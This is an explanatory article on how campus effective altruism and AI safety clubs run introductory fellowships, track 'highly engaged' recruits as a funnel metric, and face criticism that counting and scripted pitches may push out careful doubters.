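# Persuasion funnels and conversion metrics in campus AI safety fellowships

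## What are introductory fellowships, and who runs them?

An introductory fellowship is a reading and discussion program that a student club runs over a term, usually for about eight weeks. Despite the name, it is not a research post and is unpaid. Students meet weekly in small groups, where a facilitator leads discussion of the readings. Many undergraduates first encounter the case for working on AI safety this way. AI safety here means research and policy work meant to keep advanced AI systems from doing serious harm, which many people in the field think could include human extinction.

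Two kinds of club run these programs, effective altruism (EA) groups and AI safety groups. EA is a movement that tries to find the ways of doing the most good and act on them. EA groups introduce students to the movement and to the causes its members debate, such as global health, animal welfare, pandemics and AI. AI safety groups cover only AI risk. Between 2022 and 2024, several students and organizers (the students or employees who run campus groups) objected to how these clubs recruited. The clubs scripted their pitches, relied on intense retreats and counted how many students became highly committed. The critics thought this harmed students' thinking and the clubs' reputations. Defenders thought the clubs were doing ordinary outreach well, for problems that badly needed more people.

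### What the student sees

Applicants to an introductory fellowship start by filling out a form, which Columbia EA (2025) told them would take about six minutes. They give their major, say whether they have skimmed the syllabus, and list two questions that interest them (one suggested example is whether shrimp deserve moral consideration). They also describe a time when a conversation changed their mind about something important. A good answer shows both that the applicant is open-minded and that they can be persuaded, and a club reading the form cannot distinguish the two.

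Successful applicants join a section of three to five students with one or two facilitators. At Columbia, sections met for an hour on Wednesday evenings for eight weeks, with an optional free dinner and games afterwards. There was a two-week gap in the middle for midterms and for EA Global, the movement's conference, which was in New York that fall. Harvard College Effective Altruism ran seven two-hour meetings the same term, with five to eight students in each section. Students spent about half of each meeting reading the articles. The EA Forum's *Introductory fellowship* entry (2021) allows for fellowships of six to ten weeks and groups of three to ten.

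Scott and Wall-Feng, reporters for Harvard's student newspaper, describe one of these evenings in *What is Going On With Effective Altruism?* (2023). They sat in on week two of the Harvard EA group's program. Three students came on time and a fourth arrived halfway through. The discussion leaders took them through terms from that week's readings: two blog posts, a lecture, a TED talk and some charts of life expectancy. One term was "counterfactual impact", the difference between what happens if you act and what would have happened anyway. If a soup kitchen already has plenty of volunteers, one more changes very little. Others were importance (how big a problem is), tractability (how much good a given effort does) and neglectedness (how few people are already working on it).

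Near the end, a leader asked the students which of four charities they would fund, all from the top of the rankings by GiveWell, an EA organization. One student picked the fourth, which pays caregivers in Nigeria to vaccinate their babies, because vaccines seemed useful to poor people more generally. Another wondered whether growing vegetables rich in vitamin A would work better than handing out supplements. The group left several questions open. To the reporters, it felt most like a class section. But this was only one session, which a chair of the program had suggested, and global health is probably the least contentious week on the syllabus.

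After the fellowship ends, clubs offer students optional ways to stay involved. Harvard's EA group advertises coaching and career connections to its fellows. Organizers hold one-to-one talks with students who seem keen, point them to conferences, and invite them on a residential retreat of two to five days. Some fellows go on to facilitate the next round. Others take an advanced program, such as the In-Depth EA Program, which *Courses on effective altruism* lists alongside the introductory one for July and August 2026. At Harvard in 2023, fellows finished with a $10 gift card to give to a charity of their choice. The club had no central meetings, so fellows who wanted to stay involved joined one of its side groups.

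### The two curricula

Harvard's EA group calls its fellowship Arete, after a Greek word for excellence, and other EA groups have adopted the name. According to *A collection of resources for intro fellowship organisers* (2022), many groups ran an eight-week curriculum that EA Oxford developed with the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), the main organization supporting EA groups. In its *Introduction to Effective Altruism* syllabus, CEA says the core goal is to teach principles and thinking tools, and that it also wants to share arguments for working on particular problems. Its staff acknowledged that they had made "many judgement calls" and that other people would have designed a different syllabus.

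Harvard's 2023 fellowship syllabus moved from causes that most students already accept to causes that most have never considered, an order that matters for the later dispute. It began with how to compare ways of doing good, then covered global health in week two, animal welfare in week four and longtermism in week five. Longtermism is the view that future people count morally as much as people alive today. Since there could be vastly more of them, longtermists argue for putting more resources into preventing extinction, and they consider AI one of the main things that might cause it.

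The club's work could be narrower than its syllabus. Zazie Huml, who later led the Harvard EA group's global health work, told Scott and Wall-Feng that when Huml first joined, "It was only focused on longtermism and AI." The group's president, Nikola Jurkovic, answered that it tried not to present opinions unfairly biased toward any one problem, but guessed that more of its members worked on AI than on anything else. These accounts are compatible, since a club can have a fair syllabus even if nearly all its activity is in one area.

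AGI Safety Fundamentals (AGISF) focuses on AI safety instead of surveying several causes. AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly an AI that can match people across most intellectual work. Richard Ngo wrote the curriculum, and EA Cambridge, a group in the UK, ran it as an online program. When Ngo announced a new version in *AGI safety fundamentals curriculum and application* (2021), the most recent round had drawn around 150 participants and 25 facilitators. Ngo expected the course to be most useful to people with a background in mathematics, computer science or machine learning. Its topics include specification gaming, where a system meets its objective as literally stated but in a way its designers didn't want, and goal misgeneralization, where a system learns a goal that fits its training but leads to bad behavior in other situations. Interpretability, which means working out what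 happens inside a neural network, comes late in the course. By October 2023, the Centre for Effective Altruism was sharing both an alignment version and a governance version with student groups.

The format is nearly the same in both cases: weekly meetings, a facilitator, a handful of students, and a reading list that somebody else chose. The difference is how much students know when signing up, since someone who applies to an AGISF section has at least picked the subject.

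### How AI safety groups grew out of EA groups

Dedicated AI safety groups began to spread around 2022, and Harvard is a well-documented case. Xander Davies and Fiona Pollack founded the Harvard AI Safety Team (HAIST) in spring 2022. HAIST was not an EA organization, but Scott and Wall-Feng found that many members of the Harvard EA group worked with it and that EA funders paid for it. Pollack had a grant to organize the EA community at Harvard and, with the funder's approval, spent part of it on HAIST. Trevor Levin, co-president of Harvard's university-wide EA group, helped organize HAIST's retreats.

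In the fall of 2022, HAIST and its sister group, MIT AI Alignment (MAIA), grew from about 15 students reading papers together once a week into two large clubs. *Update on Harvard AI Safety Team and MIT AI Alignment* (2022) reports that more than 230 people applied to the introductory fellowship and about 130 enrolled, in 13 sections. By early December about 60 were still attending. The organizers had extended AGISF from seven weeks of 90-minute meetings to ten weeks of two-hour meetings so that students could do all the reading in the room, over food. They thought this improved comprehension and discussion.

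HAIST and MAIA also changed the pitch. An EA group asks students how they can do the most good. HAIST and MAIA advertised through advanced computer science and mathematics classes and presented alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend) as an interesting technical problem that was also important. Nearly all their facilitators had done research on the topic they were teaching, whereas an EA fellowship's facilitator may be a sophomore who took the course last term. The organizers also listed their mistakes. Attrition at MIT was high, and the most popular material, on interpretability, came in weeks seven and eight, after many participants had left. The introductory program also took up most of the attention the organizers had meant to spend on research and on training in machine learning.

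Both clubs still run introductory programs. Harvard's group, now the AI Safety Student Team (AISST), describes its *Introductory Technical AI Safety Fellowship* as an eight-week reading group that has drawn over a hundred applicants a semester and accepted around half. MAIA's *AI Safety Fundamentals* (2026) also lasts eight weeks and assigns no work outside the meetings.

### Who supported them

The clubs had unusual backing for student societies. According to *Updates on CEA's Pilot University Program* (2024), CEA offers EA groups advice for organizers, money for activities, organizer retreats and a library of ready-made materials. A new organizer could therefore start a fellowship without writing a syllabus or a facilitator's guide.

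The Global Challenges Project (GCP) offered a next step by running three-day workshops for students from many universities. For one of the earlier workshops, held in Berkeley over a Thanksgiving break, GCP invited "students interested in effective altruism" to think seriously about existential risk from AI and biotechnology. Attendance was free and travel support was available. For 2025, GCP planned six workshops in Boston, Oxford and Berkeley, and described them as workshops on AI safety and biosecurity. Kairos has since taken over the program.

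Much of this was funded by Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that gets most of its money from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. It changed its name to Coefficient Giving in November 2025. It funded GCP's summer program for EA group leaders, and through its *University Organizer Fellowship* it paid individual students to run clubs, which itself became a grievance. It also funded the AI safety groups. According to Good Ventures' *Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative* grant record, Open Philanthropy recommended $1,170,000 in October 2024 to the Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative, a nonprofit that supports AISST and MAIA, for the two clubs' operating costs. Few student societies have budgets near that size. Because the same funder supported both kinds of club, calling a club an AI safety group instead of an EA group did not by itself mean that its funder had different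 goals for it.

### Funnel and conversion

A funnel is a model of recruitment as a series of stages, with fewer people at each one. Many students hear of a group, some apply, fewer finish the fellowship, and a handful change their careers. Conversion is a person's move from one stage to the next, especially into the small group at the end, whom CEA labels "highly engaged EAs". At Harvard and MIT in fall 2022, for example, 230 people applied, 130 (about 57 percent) enrolled, and 60 of those (about 46 percent) were still attending in December. These percentages don't show why people left or whether those who stayed had thought harder than those who left.

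The EA community was using this vocabulary before the critics were. The EA Forum's 2021 definition of an introductory fellowship placed it in the "early/middle part" of a group's funnel. Ashley Lin, who was helping to run the fellowship at the University of Pennsylvania's EA group, complained in *We need alternatives to Intro EA Fellowships* (2021) that the funnel was too slow, and called for programs that would let interested students move "as quickly as they'd like through the EA funnel". Lin argued that when students met for only an hour a week, they lost excitement and forgot context between meetings, and that busy students would rather give up one weekend than eight evenings.

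Lin proposed four replacements. In the first, students would do all the readings on a three-day retreat. In the second, they would read at their own pace and meet with others who had reached the same week's readings. The third swapped much of the reading for small projects. The fourth was a three-week "sprint" meant mainly to find the most promising students and then "aggressively reach out to them" with one-to-ones and invitation-only events.

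The two versions seem at odds, because the student sets the speed in the self-paced one, while in the sprint the organizer chooses who moves ahead and does much to pull them along. Lin's post mainly called for more speed, but Lin was already worried about rushed persuasion. Lin wrote that eight weeks gives people time to reflect, talk to others and do their own cause prioritization (comparing the world's problems to decide which to work on), and thought that someone who changed career after a three-day retreat might have updated too fast.

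### The critics, and how far their case reaches

Theo Hawking published *Bad omens in current community building* on the EA Forum, the movement's discussion site, on 12 May 2022. Hawking already knew about EA before university, but found the local group's friendliness forced and stayed away. Hawking came round later through older EAs who never tried to persuade anyone. Dave Banerjee published a critique in August 2023. Banerjee had taken and facilitated the Arete fellowship at Columbia and led the university's EA group for a year before resigning and stepping away from the movement. Hawking mostly describes the people the funnel lost, while Banerjee describes taking part in it and running it.

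Both of them wrote about EA groups, whose programs covered many causes and led toward AI safety, so their criticisms apply only partly to AI safety groups. Part of their complaint is that students came to talk about doing good and left with one particular answer. That complaint applies much less to a club with AI safety in its name. Hawking made a partial exception for the field, saying that a focus on producing a few highly committed people "does broadly make sense for something like AI safety", where one person working on the problem may be worth more than a hundred sympathetic onlookers. Their complaints about pressure and haste are more applicable, because the AI safety groups kept the weekly sections, the retreats and the special attention to the keenest students. How well they apply depends on what a given club does, and there is less published evidence on that for AI safety groups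 than for EA groups.

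## What did organizers count, and what happens when the count becomes a target?

The metric CEA cared about most was the number of highly engaged EAs (HEAs) a group produced. CEA used the term for people who understand EA principles well, reason well, and take significant action on those principles, such as making a career plan. Hawking's critique is largely about what happens when organizers try to raise that number.

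### The benchmark

CEA gave this definition while explaining its Campus Specialist program, which hired people for at least two years to build up EA groups at top universities. CEA launched the program around the end of 2021 and set goals for the three years to 2024. Its benchmark was for each Campus Specialist to help at least eight people a year become highly engaged. CEA thought the best campuses were already producing eight to ten a year. Answering questions about the launch, a member of the team managing the program wrote that the "guiding star" was to create the most HEAs "per FTE of staff capacity", meaning per full-time-equivalent employee.

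Dividing the count by staff time favors students who need less of it. Suppose one student needs ten hours of an organizer's time before changing plans, and another needs forty because she wants to work through her objections first. Each adds one to the count, so an organizer who went strictly by the ratio would leave the second student until last.

CEA also planned to choose its methods this way. The same staff member described the team as still in "exploration mode" and keen to compare new tactics with the existing model. If a Campus Specialist found a better way to create HEAs, CEA would pass it on to other campuses, potentially hundreds. A flaw in the measure could therefore do damage far beyond the first campus it affected.

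CEA closed the program in 2022, though it said the case for building the movement at top universities was still very strong.

### The case for counting

The main argument for aiming at HEAs is that some people do far more good than others. In *Some advice the CEA groups team gives to new university group organizers* (2022), Jessica McCurdy of CEA's university groups team argued that someone who picks a career through careful cause prioritization is likely to have orders of magnitude more impact than someone who only redirects part of their donations. If so, a group that helps one student into such a career may have achieved more than one that leaves a hundred students mildly interested, and the length of a group's mailing list is a poor measure of its impact. McCurdy advised organizers to recruit broadly at the start of term, then divide their time roughly in proportion to impact, with lots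 of one-to-ones for the most committed members.

CEA made a rough estimate of the dollar value of this, starting from an estimate by 80,000 Hours, an EA careers organization, that a person in one of the most useful roles creates millions of dollars of value a year. CEA assumed $2 million a year for 40 years and a discount rate of 20 percent, which makes value count for a sixth less with each year of delay. One career is then worth $2 million × (1 − 1.2⁻⁴⁰) / 0.2, or about $10 million, and ten careers are worth about $100 million. CEA's figure for ten people was around $80 million, which is close to the formula's result if the valuable work starts a year later.

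CEA said the real figure was lower because some of these students would have found EA anyway, and it expected adjusting for this to reduce the total several-fold. But a Campus Specialist with no work experience started on $66,900 to $80,000 in the US, and even one-hundredth of the $80 million would be at least ten times that salary. People who believed anything like these numbers had an obvious reason to count HEAs and try to get more of them.

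The calculation also favors people who start sooner. At a 20 percent discount rate, about 60 percent of a career's value falls in its first five years, and a career that starts two years later is worth about 30 percent less. A graduate who takes two years to check the arguments before acting is therefore valued less. Checking them could improve the later work enough to make up for the delay, but CEA's formula doesn't account for that.

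CEA also thought students were at a good age to reach, because university was the last time most people would seriously consider so many careers. Claire Zabel, a grantmaker who had given tens of millions of dollars to efforts to build EA, told CEA that top universities might be the best place for outreach anywhere, partly because students are at the critical age for taking on new values and career plans. Their age is also a reason to be careful with them, since people who are still forming their values are easier to rush.

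Few people were available to do the work. Buck Shlegeris, who helped manage a fund that paid for EA community building, gave an estimate for a capable student at a suitable university whose group had fewer than two full-time staff. He thought there was an 80 percent chance that the best use of the student's time at university would include at least a full year's worth of organizing. CEA's cautionary example was Stanford, where the group went quiet in 2016 and had one active member for several years. CEA thought the movement had "probably lost a few" people as valuable as the group's earlier members. Those losses are also invisible, since nobody can name the students who would have joined an active group. CEA was willing to count unseen losses from too little outreach, and Hawking wanted it to take those from bad outreach seriously as well.

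The best data CEA offered came from Open Philanthropy, which surveyed 217 people it expected to have especially valuable careers from a longtermist point of view. On average, they first heard of EA or similar ideas at college age. They listed local groups more often than anything else when asked what had mattered most to their impact. Four university groups (Oxford, Cambridge, Stanford and Harvard) accounted for 40 to 55 percent of the impact the survey credited to groups of any kind.

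This is decent evidence that a student group can matter a lot to someone who ends up in such a career. But Open Philanthropy surveyed only people who had, so its data can't show how many equally able students met a group and didn't stay involved. CEA's announcement drew a similar objection. CEA had listed former organizers who now held good jobs in the movement as proof that organizing builds skills. A reader pointed out that this ignored the denominator, because a large share of committed EAs had been organizers and plenty of them might have done well anyway. CEA agreed that it should have been more careful.

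### Surrounding newcomers with committed people

An organizer with a target for HEAs still needs a way to produce them. One attempt at a method is *A model for engagement growth in universities*, a forum post by a co-founder of EA Croatia who had since joined the EA community in Cambridge, Massachusetts. The author thought groups should optimize for the number of highly engaged people, because a handful of them produce most of the value.

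The model rests on two claims. The first is that people's engagement depends heavily on how engaged the people around them are. The second is that high engagement is sticky, meaning that people who have changed career plans and settled into the community rarely drift back. The author admitted that the evidence for stickiness was mostly intuition, and expected an uncommitted person among committed people to change faster than a committed person among people who don't care.

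If both claims are right, organizers should control the mix of HEAs and newcomers at events. The post recommends that HEAs make up at least 30 percent of every social, and that some socials consist mostly of HEAs, with a few promising newcomers "sprinkled in". Once those newcomers are highly engaged, organizers bring in a few more and repeat. For retreats, the author suggested giving 10 to 30 percent of the places to promising people and the rest to people who were as engaged as possible. That means nine committed people for each newcomer at 10 percent, four at 20 percent, and a little over two at 30 percent. The author was unsure about the right ratio and thought it mattered a lot, since going from 10 to 20 percent doubles the number of newcomers who get the exposure.

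A campus with too few HEAs could invite some from other campuses. The author had seen this work in Cambridge, where committed people from Stanford and Brown visited at the start of a fall semester and spent a lot of time with a few promising students, including the author. Some of those students had since become HEAs.

Fellowships have a modest role here. They get people to do the readings, and they let organizers spend enough time with newcomers to spot the promising ones, whom they can then move further along the funnel. The deeper change is supposed to come from company. Newcomers meet people who have rearranged their lives around EA and start to think that they could do the same. They get help with projects and leave with things to read. They also hear other members call highly engaged people "superhuman", and they want some of that status. (In the comments, the author agreed that groups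 should praise what people do and avoid hero worship.)

Much of this is how any subculture works, and a student who wants to do research learns a lot from spending time with researchers. But the social part of the process would work about equally well if the ideas were false. The author saw this danger and wanted members to keep high epistemic standards, but called how to do so "mostly a mystery". The post also warns that newcomers who cluster together at a retreat may amplify "epistemically unsound objections". Some objections are unsound, but when four in five people in the room are already committed, those people mostly decide which ones.

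The post's definition of an HEA is also looser than CEA's. It defines HEAs "roughly" as people who put most of their energy into EA cause areas, and it omits CEA's requirement that they reason well. By that definition, a student who copied their friends counts the same as one who worked through the arguments.

A commenter agreed that the approach would fairly reliably create HEAs but worried about a "cool kids club". Students who weren't invited might conclude they weren't good enough for EA. The commenter also thought the method would grow slowly, because it needs several committed people for each newcomer, and suggested one-to-one mentoring as a compromise.

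### What a real funnel can and can't tell you

The fall 2022 figures from the Harvard and MIT AI safety groups are unusually clear. They cover attendance, and HEAs don't come into them.

| Stage | Students | Share of previous stage | Share of applicants |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Applied | over 230 | | 100% |
| Enrolled | about 130 | 57% | 57% |
| Still attending in early December | about 60 | 46% | 26% |

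Roughly one applicant in four was still attending at the end. That may be a reasonable rate for a voluntary program with two-hour meetings and no course credit, but there is no obvious standard to compare it with.

The 57 percent is hard to interpret because it reflects both whom organizers admitted and which admitted applicants chose to enroll. About 100 people applied but never enrolled, and the totals don't separate those the groups turned down from those who lost interest.

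The 46 percent is even harder to interpret. *Update on Harvard AI Safety Team and MIT AI Alignment* offers guesses about why MIT lost more students than Harvard: the program started later, MIT had no office, fewer groups of friends took part together, and MIT students may dislike reading groups. These guesses are sensible, and all of them concern logistics and format. The organizers may well be right that logistics explains most of the difference, but an attendance sheet doesn't show whether a student stopped coming because they found the case for AI risk weak or because they had problem sets due.

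The same organizers also ran two weekly AI governance groups, which began with 15 people and kept 14. That 93 percent retention rate was about double the introductory fellowship's. But the groups were tiny, and students who sign up for something that specialized probably already care about it, so the higher rate doesn't show that the groups taught better or persuaded more. An organizer who only wanted to raise the retention rate could do it most easily by admitting only people who were already convinced.

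The totals also don't show who would have become involved anyway. The groups had recruited partly through networks of friends, and everyone who applied knew that the subject was AI safety. Some of the 60 would surely have found the field without a fellowship, especially since ChatGPT came out that same fall. To estimate how many, the groups could have filled some places by lottery and, a year or two later, compared the students who won a place with those who didn't. They sometimes assigned different readings to different sections to see which students preferred. That sort of test can improve a syllabus, but it doesn't measure the program's effect on anyone's career.

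The numbers for Harvard's undergraduate EA group are vaguer. Its president told Scott and Wall-Feng that between 20 and 50 students took part in its regular programming, out of hundreds on the mailing lists. One of the program's chairs guessed that about 40 people had taken the introductory fellowship the previous fall. If the president is unsure whether the group has 20 regulars or 50, its leaders probably don't know much about the people who left.

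### How a count could filter out doubters

Goodhart's law is the idea that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. McCurdy told new organizers that attendance is "highly vulnerable to Goodharting", because free snacks will bring in more people without making them care any more about the ideas. The number of HEAs is harder to inflate this way, because snacks don't persuade people to change careers. But Hawking worried that organizers who tried to maximize that number could still end up with the wrong people, even if every HEA they counted was real.

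Hawking thought the trouble began when strategy passed from the people at the center of EA to student organizers. The people at the center had pictured a larger movement that also reasoned and coordinated well. Students who had known about EA for less than a year were instead told something like "make other people as enthusiastic as you are, and we'll judge you by how many HEAs there are in June." These new organizers had no way of working out that good reasoning and coordination were also part of the goal.

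Such an organizer learns very little from the people who leave. When someone comes to an introductory talk and never returns, usually nobody finds out why. If an organizer asks, the student may give whatever answer ends the conversation soonest. Students who have heard bad things about the group never come at all, so nobody can ask them. The group's records therefore mostly describe the people it won over, with almost nothing about those it put off.

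Zazie Huml, the student who later led the Harvard EA group's global health work, would probably have been one of those missing people without one conversation. Huml told Scott and Wall-Feng that the first semester had felt like "this is not for me, this is not my community". Then someone in the group encouraged Huml to take another look and said there would be resources for anyone who took the initiative. Huml went on to run several projects, including a study of the sources of lead exposure in lower-income countries.

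Organizers can see quick agreement immediately, but they have much more trouble seeing the value of someone who takes three years to come round or never fully does. Hawking asked whether one committed EA in government is worth more than a hundred civil servants who have thought seriously about the ideas and will take a call from someone in the movement. Hawking didn't know, but the committed EA is much easier to point to as a success. In a survey of EA leaders that Hawking cited, government and policy expertise came first among the skills the movement lacked, followed by management and the ability to work out what matters most. Technical AI expertise came sixth. Hawking suspected that people with several of the higher-ranked skills were less likely than average to sign up quickly.

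Hawking then imagined two students, Alice and Bob, at their first fellowship meeting. Alice has met many people with strange and total worldviews. She expects them to have arguments she can't answer on the spot, because she's an undergraduate and they have prepared, so she suspends judgment. When she disputes some of the assumptions, the facilitators thank her and keep building on them, and she is unimpressed. Bob has arrived at university feeling aimless and would secretly like someone to tell him what to do. The arguments impress him deeply. He isn't sure they're right and doesn't know how he would find out if they were wrong, but he wants them to be right.

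Suppose an organizer believes that CEA hired them to add ten HEAs. With a free afternoon, they could talk to Bob about becoming an organizer or to Alice about the foundations of ethics. Hawking accepted that choosing Bob might be right in a given case. The damage comes when many organizers make the same choice for years. Bob then becomes an organizer himself and recruits people the way that worked on him.

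Hawking imagined a method that produces ten HEAs a year, two of whom can do the organizer's job. If all the organizers continue, one becomes three after a year, nine after two and 27 after three. At that rate, most members of the movement would soon be new, and most would be the kind of student the method favors.

Hawking called this a speculative model, and Alice and Bob are invented, but Alice is based on a real case. A friend of Hawking's at another university took an introductory fellowship where the organizers invited criticism in the first session. When the friend offered some, the organizers seemed grateful but gave no satisfying answer, then built on the disputed claims without returning to them. The case shows that an organizer can sincerely welcome criticism and still lose the critic, though one case can't show how often this happens.

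Suppose 100 students join a fellowship. Twenty are doubters, who push back on the arguments, and 80 are quick adopters, who tend to go along with them. The organizers can use one of two methods.

| | Method A | Method B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Doubters who become HEAs (of 20) | 0% = 0 | 15% = 3 |
| Quick adopters who become HEAs (of 80) | 10% = 8 | 5% = 4 |
| Total HEAs | 8 | 7 |

An organizer going by the total would choose A, which meets CEA's benchmark of eight and loses every doubter.

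Whether that is a mistake depends on how valuable the doubters are. Say a doubter who becomes an HEA is worth v times as much as a quick adopter who does. Method A is then worth 8 and method B is worth 3v + 4, so B is better whenever v is more than 4/3. If doubters are worth no more than quick adopters, the method with the higher count, A, is better.

A ratio of 4/3 is a low bar for people who believe that individuals' impact varies by orders of magnitude. Defenders of counting wanted to count HEAs because a few people matter enormously, but if that is true, which people become HEAs should matter much more than whether there are seven or eight of them. Hawking's argument still requires careful doubters to be overrepresented among the few who matter most. That's plausible for a field where much of the work is finding mistakes in other people's reasoning, but Hawking offered no data for it.

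In this example, if each of the 80 quick adopters has an independent 10 percent chance of becoming an HEA, method A averages eight a year with a standard deviation of about 2.7, so five or eleven would be an ordinary result. Method B would beat method A in about one year in three by luck. A group therefore can't learn much about its methods from a single year's count, and an organizer who changes methods after a bad year may be reacting to chance. This weakens the filter that Hawking feared, at least on any one campus, but it also makes the count less useful for CEA's purpose of finding out which tactics worked.

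### How well the replies hold up

Part of the answer to Hawking is already in CEA's definition, which requires HEAs to reason well. Applying the definition strictly could correct the bias. In the invented example, suppose CEA had checked every new HEA and removed the quick adopters who couldn't explain why they believed what they did. If a quarter of the quick adopters failed, each method would be left with six HEAs. If half failed, method B would have five and method A would have four.

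This is hard to apply. You can find out whether a student has a new career plan by asking. Judging whether they reason well takes long conversations and some skill, and the person best placed to judge is often the organizer whose success depends on the answer. It's also easy to mistake agreement for good reasoning when you think the conclusion is obviously right. The engagement growth post shows that at least one organizer had dropped the reasoning requirement from the working definition.

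CEA also told organizers not to chase numbers blindly. About ten weeks after Hawking's post, McCurdy advised them to resist the urge to "evangelize or persuade" and to avoid using sales-funnel tactics on people who were drifting away. The most promising students are likely to ask questions that nobody has answered yet, so McCurdy also advised organizers to admit when they don't know something, which should help them keep students like Alice.

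But McCurdy's warning about Goodhart's law was about attendance, and the suggested alternative was to concentrate on the most engaged members. Organizers are also advised to check whether women, ethnic minorities or poorer students are dropping out disproportionately, since that would suggest the group is unwelcoming, but to accept it when people leave because they aren't convinced by the core ideas. Accepting it is often right, and kinder than pestering them. But a student who leaves because nobody answered a good objection also looks unconvinced, so an organizer following this advice could lose many students like Alice and think nothing was wrong.

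Another reply is that organizers weren't really aiming at HEAs. A commenter on Hawking's post, who had recently talked to organizers at Stanford, MIT, Harvard, Columbia and the University of Pennsylvania, said they tended to define success as good research, good jobs and ambitious new projects. The commenter complained that the HEA label measures whether someone shares the movement's goals but not how capable they are, and said the organizers were usually well aware of this. The commenter suspected that people talked publicly about engagement because it sounds fairer, since anyone can become engaged but few people can become brilliant.

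Research and jobs are closer than engagement to what these groups ultimately want, so this does count against Hawking. But the evidence is thin, because the commenter had met only one organizer from Pennsylvania, knew less about Harvard than about the others, and allowed that organizers might describe their aims differently to other people. A student's first research job may also come years after the fellowship. An organizer deciding whom to meet this week needs an earlier sign, and the most obvious one is how keen a student seems.

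A slightly later example comes from Columbia's group. In *University EA Groups Need Fixing*, Banerjee (2023) described asking a fellowship section in its final week which problem was most pressing. Two of the five students picked AI safety, two picked global health and one picked climate change. The two who picked AI safety had no background in the field, which Banerjee later thought should have been a warning sign. At the time, Banerjee worked to get those two to apply for conferences, workshops and advanced fellowships, and didn't follow up with the other three. After running a retreat for new members from four universities, Banerjee felt like a failure for not having convinced any of them to take EA seriously, despite knowing that this wasn't supposed to be the goal.

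As far as the account shows, no one had set Banerjee a quota. This may be its most useful detail, because it shows that an organizer can pick up a target from what other people in the movement praise, even when the official advice is to care about something else. The account is one openly disillusioned person's recollection, but it is easier to believe because Banerjee was describing their own choices, including unflattering ones.

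In a reply under Banerjee's post, a commenter who appears to be William MacAskill, a philosopher who helped start the EA movement, accepted the general point. The commenter wrote that people want their local group to succeed, and that it's much easier to track the "number of new AI safety researchers" than the number of people who have thought deeply and reached their own well-considered conclusions. For an EA group, the number of new AI safety researchers is a worse target than HEAs, because a student who thinks hard for a year and chooses global health is a success by CEA's definition but adds nothing to that number.

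Counting researchers makes much more sense for an AI safety group, because producing them is its stated purpose. Even Hawking made a partial exception for this field. The Harvard and MIT groups also gave extra attention to participants who combined strong interest with technical skill, and introduced them to professionals. This partly answers the complaint about capability.

Hawking's concession had a limit. A small number of AI safety researchers probably do most of the valuable work, and Hawking believed that those few have unusually good epistemics. A group that recruits more researchers by being less careful about how they reason might be "trading the best for the worst". The same condition on v applies here, in the field where v may be largest. It's also hardest to check here, because it takes years to learn who the best researchers in a cohort were, and nobody will ever know whether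 the people who left in week two would have been among them.

Hawking suggested offering pizza to fellows who dropped out, in exchange for their reasons for leaving. Organizers should ask everyone who left, including those who never seemed especially promising. Hawking also thought senior people in EA should be slower to praise organizers who report a lot of new HEAs, and should coach and monitor them more closely, because a very high count is what you'd expect if an organizer were sacrificing something else to get it.

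CEA was still using the number of highly engaged people as a target in October 2024, when it announced plans for more intensive support at ten top universities, including Harvard, Stanford and Oxford. Its targets for each group by the 2026–27 academic year included at least eight new highly engaged people a year, at least 50 students completing introductory fellowships, and 15 to 20 members attending EA conferences. In a footnote, CEA said it didn't want organizers to "naively optimize" for these goals and might change them. In another, it acknowledged that organizers had sometimes been overly zealous in the past, but considered the groups "pretty far from that world right now". CEA also listed good epistemics as a goal but didn't set a number for each group. It hoped that at least two of the ten would set an example that new organizers could follow.

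## When does a pitch stop being an explanation?

Organizers who wanted more highly engaged members had to start with students who knew nothing about EA, and Hawking's most concrete complaints are about those early conversations. Some organizers introduced EA by reading from a script. Some kept notes on students, without asking them, in a CRM, which is software companies use to track customers. Many organizers didn't see why anyone would mind. One of Hawking's friends said he would "run far" from almost any group that tried to recruit him with a speech somebody else had written, even if its beliefs seemed harmless.

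Hawking also thought that many organizers saw their job as persuading students of certain truths and coaxing them into certain careers. One organizer admitted that if some series of moves would turn a new undergraduate into an AI safety researcher, they would "kind of want to" play those moves. The friend whose fellowship organizers had welcomed his criticism, then built on it without answering it, called this attitude "too EA". He meant that it appears to let you choose for yourself while "not-so-subtly trying to push you in a specific direction".

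People can object to a pitch on three separate grounds. The first is that students don't know someone is keeping notes on them or reading them a script. The second is that organizers argue carefully for a claim but merely thank students who raise objections to it. The third is that the organizer has already decided what the student should end up believing or doing. These problems don't always occur together. A street preacher hides nothing but has already settled on the conclusion, and a club could keep secret files on its members and still run fair debates.

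| Practice | Complaint | Wrong in itself? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reading a talk from a script | Concealment, if the speaker passes it off as their own | No |
| Keeping notes on students without asking | Concealment | Yes for private conversations, much less so for attendance |
| Thanking a critic, then building on the disputed claim | Uneven treatment of objections | Only if nobody comes back to it |
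| Asking doubters for their reasons, but not believers | Uneven treatment of objections | Yes |
| Teaching familiar causes before strange ones | Fixed conclusion, at most | No |
| Playing whatever moves produce an AI safety researcher | Fixed conclusion, and usually concealment | Yes |

### Scripts

The scripts were public. A commenter under *Bad Omens in Current Community Building* linked to a "ready-to-go" transcript of an introductory EA talk from GCP, which ran the student workshops, and to slides with a suggested script from a resource site for EA groups. Both sources encouraged speakers to adapt the talk, though the commenter doubted that many would.

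Jeyapragasan, who had run Stanford's EA group, wrote out a talk of this kind word for word, including the pauses, in *Intro to Effective Altruism Presentation Script (~35 Min Version)*. After a personal story, the speaker compares two ways to spend $500. It could screen about two people for lung cancer, which gives people about ten extra days of life on average, or provide 50 bed nets, which protect around 100 children from malaria for three years. The audience then ranks five programs in rural Kenya by how much they raised school attendance per dollar. Free uniforms did about twice as well as merit scholarships, deworming did about 20 times as well as uniforms, and telling parents about the benefits of education did about 1.5 times as well as deworming. The best program did about 60 times as well as scholarships, and the speaker concludes that intuition isn't a good enough guide.

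That's good teaching, but a little later the speaker says that neglected causes often look weird, and that when an idea seems weird "it can be especially important to take it seriously". Some weird ideas do deserve this, but plenty of ideas are neglected because they're wrong, and a listener's feeling that something is off may be the first sign. The part on longtermism then gives two reasons for the view and none against it. Jeyapragasan does raise some objections elsewhere, such as that comparing causes seems cold, and answers them immediately.

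The talk would be just as one-sided if the speaker had written it from scratch, and a lecturer who reads a balanced talk from notes misleads nobody. But a script also lets speakers pass off someone else's words as their own. Jeyapragasan put the personal passages in bold and suggested that speakers change them. A speaker who left them unchanged would be lying, because they would be telling a stranger's life story as their own.

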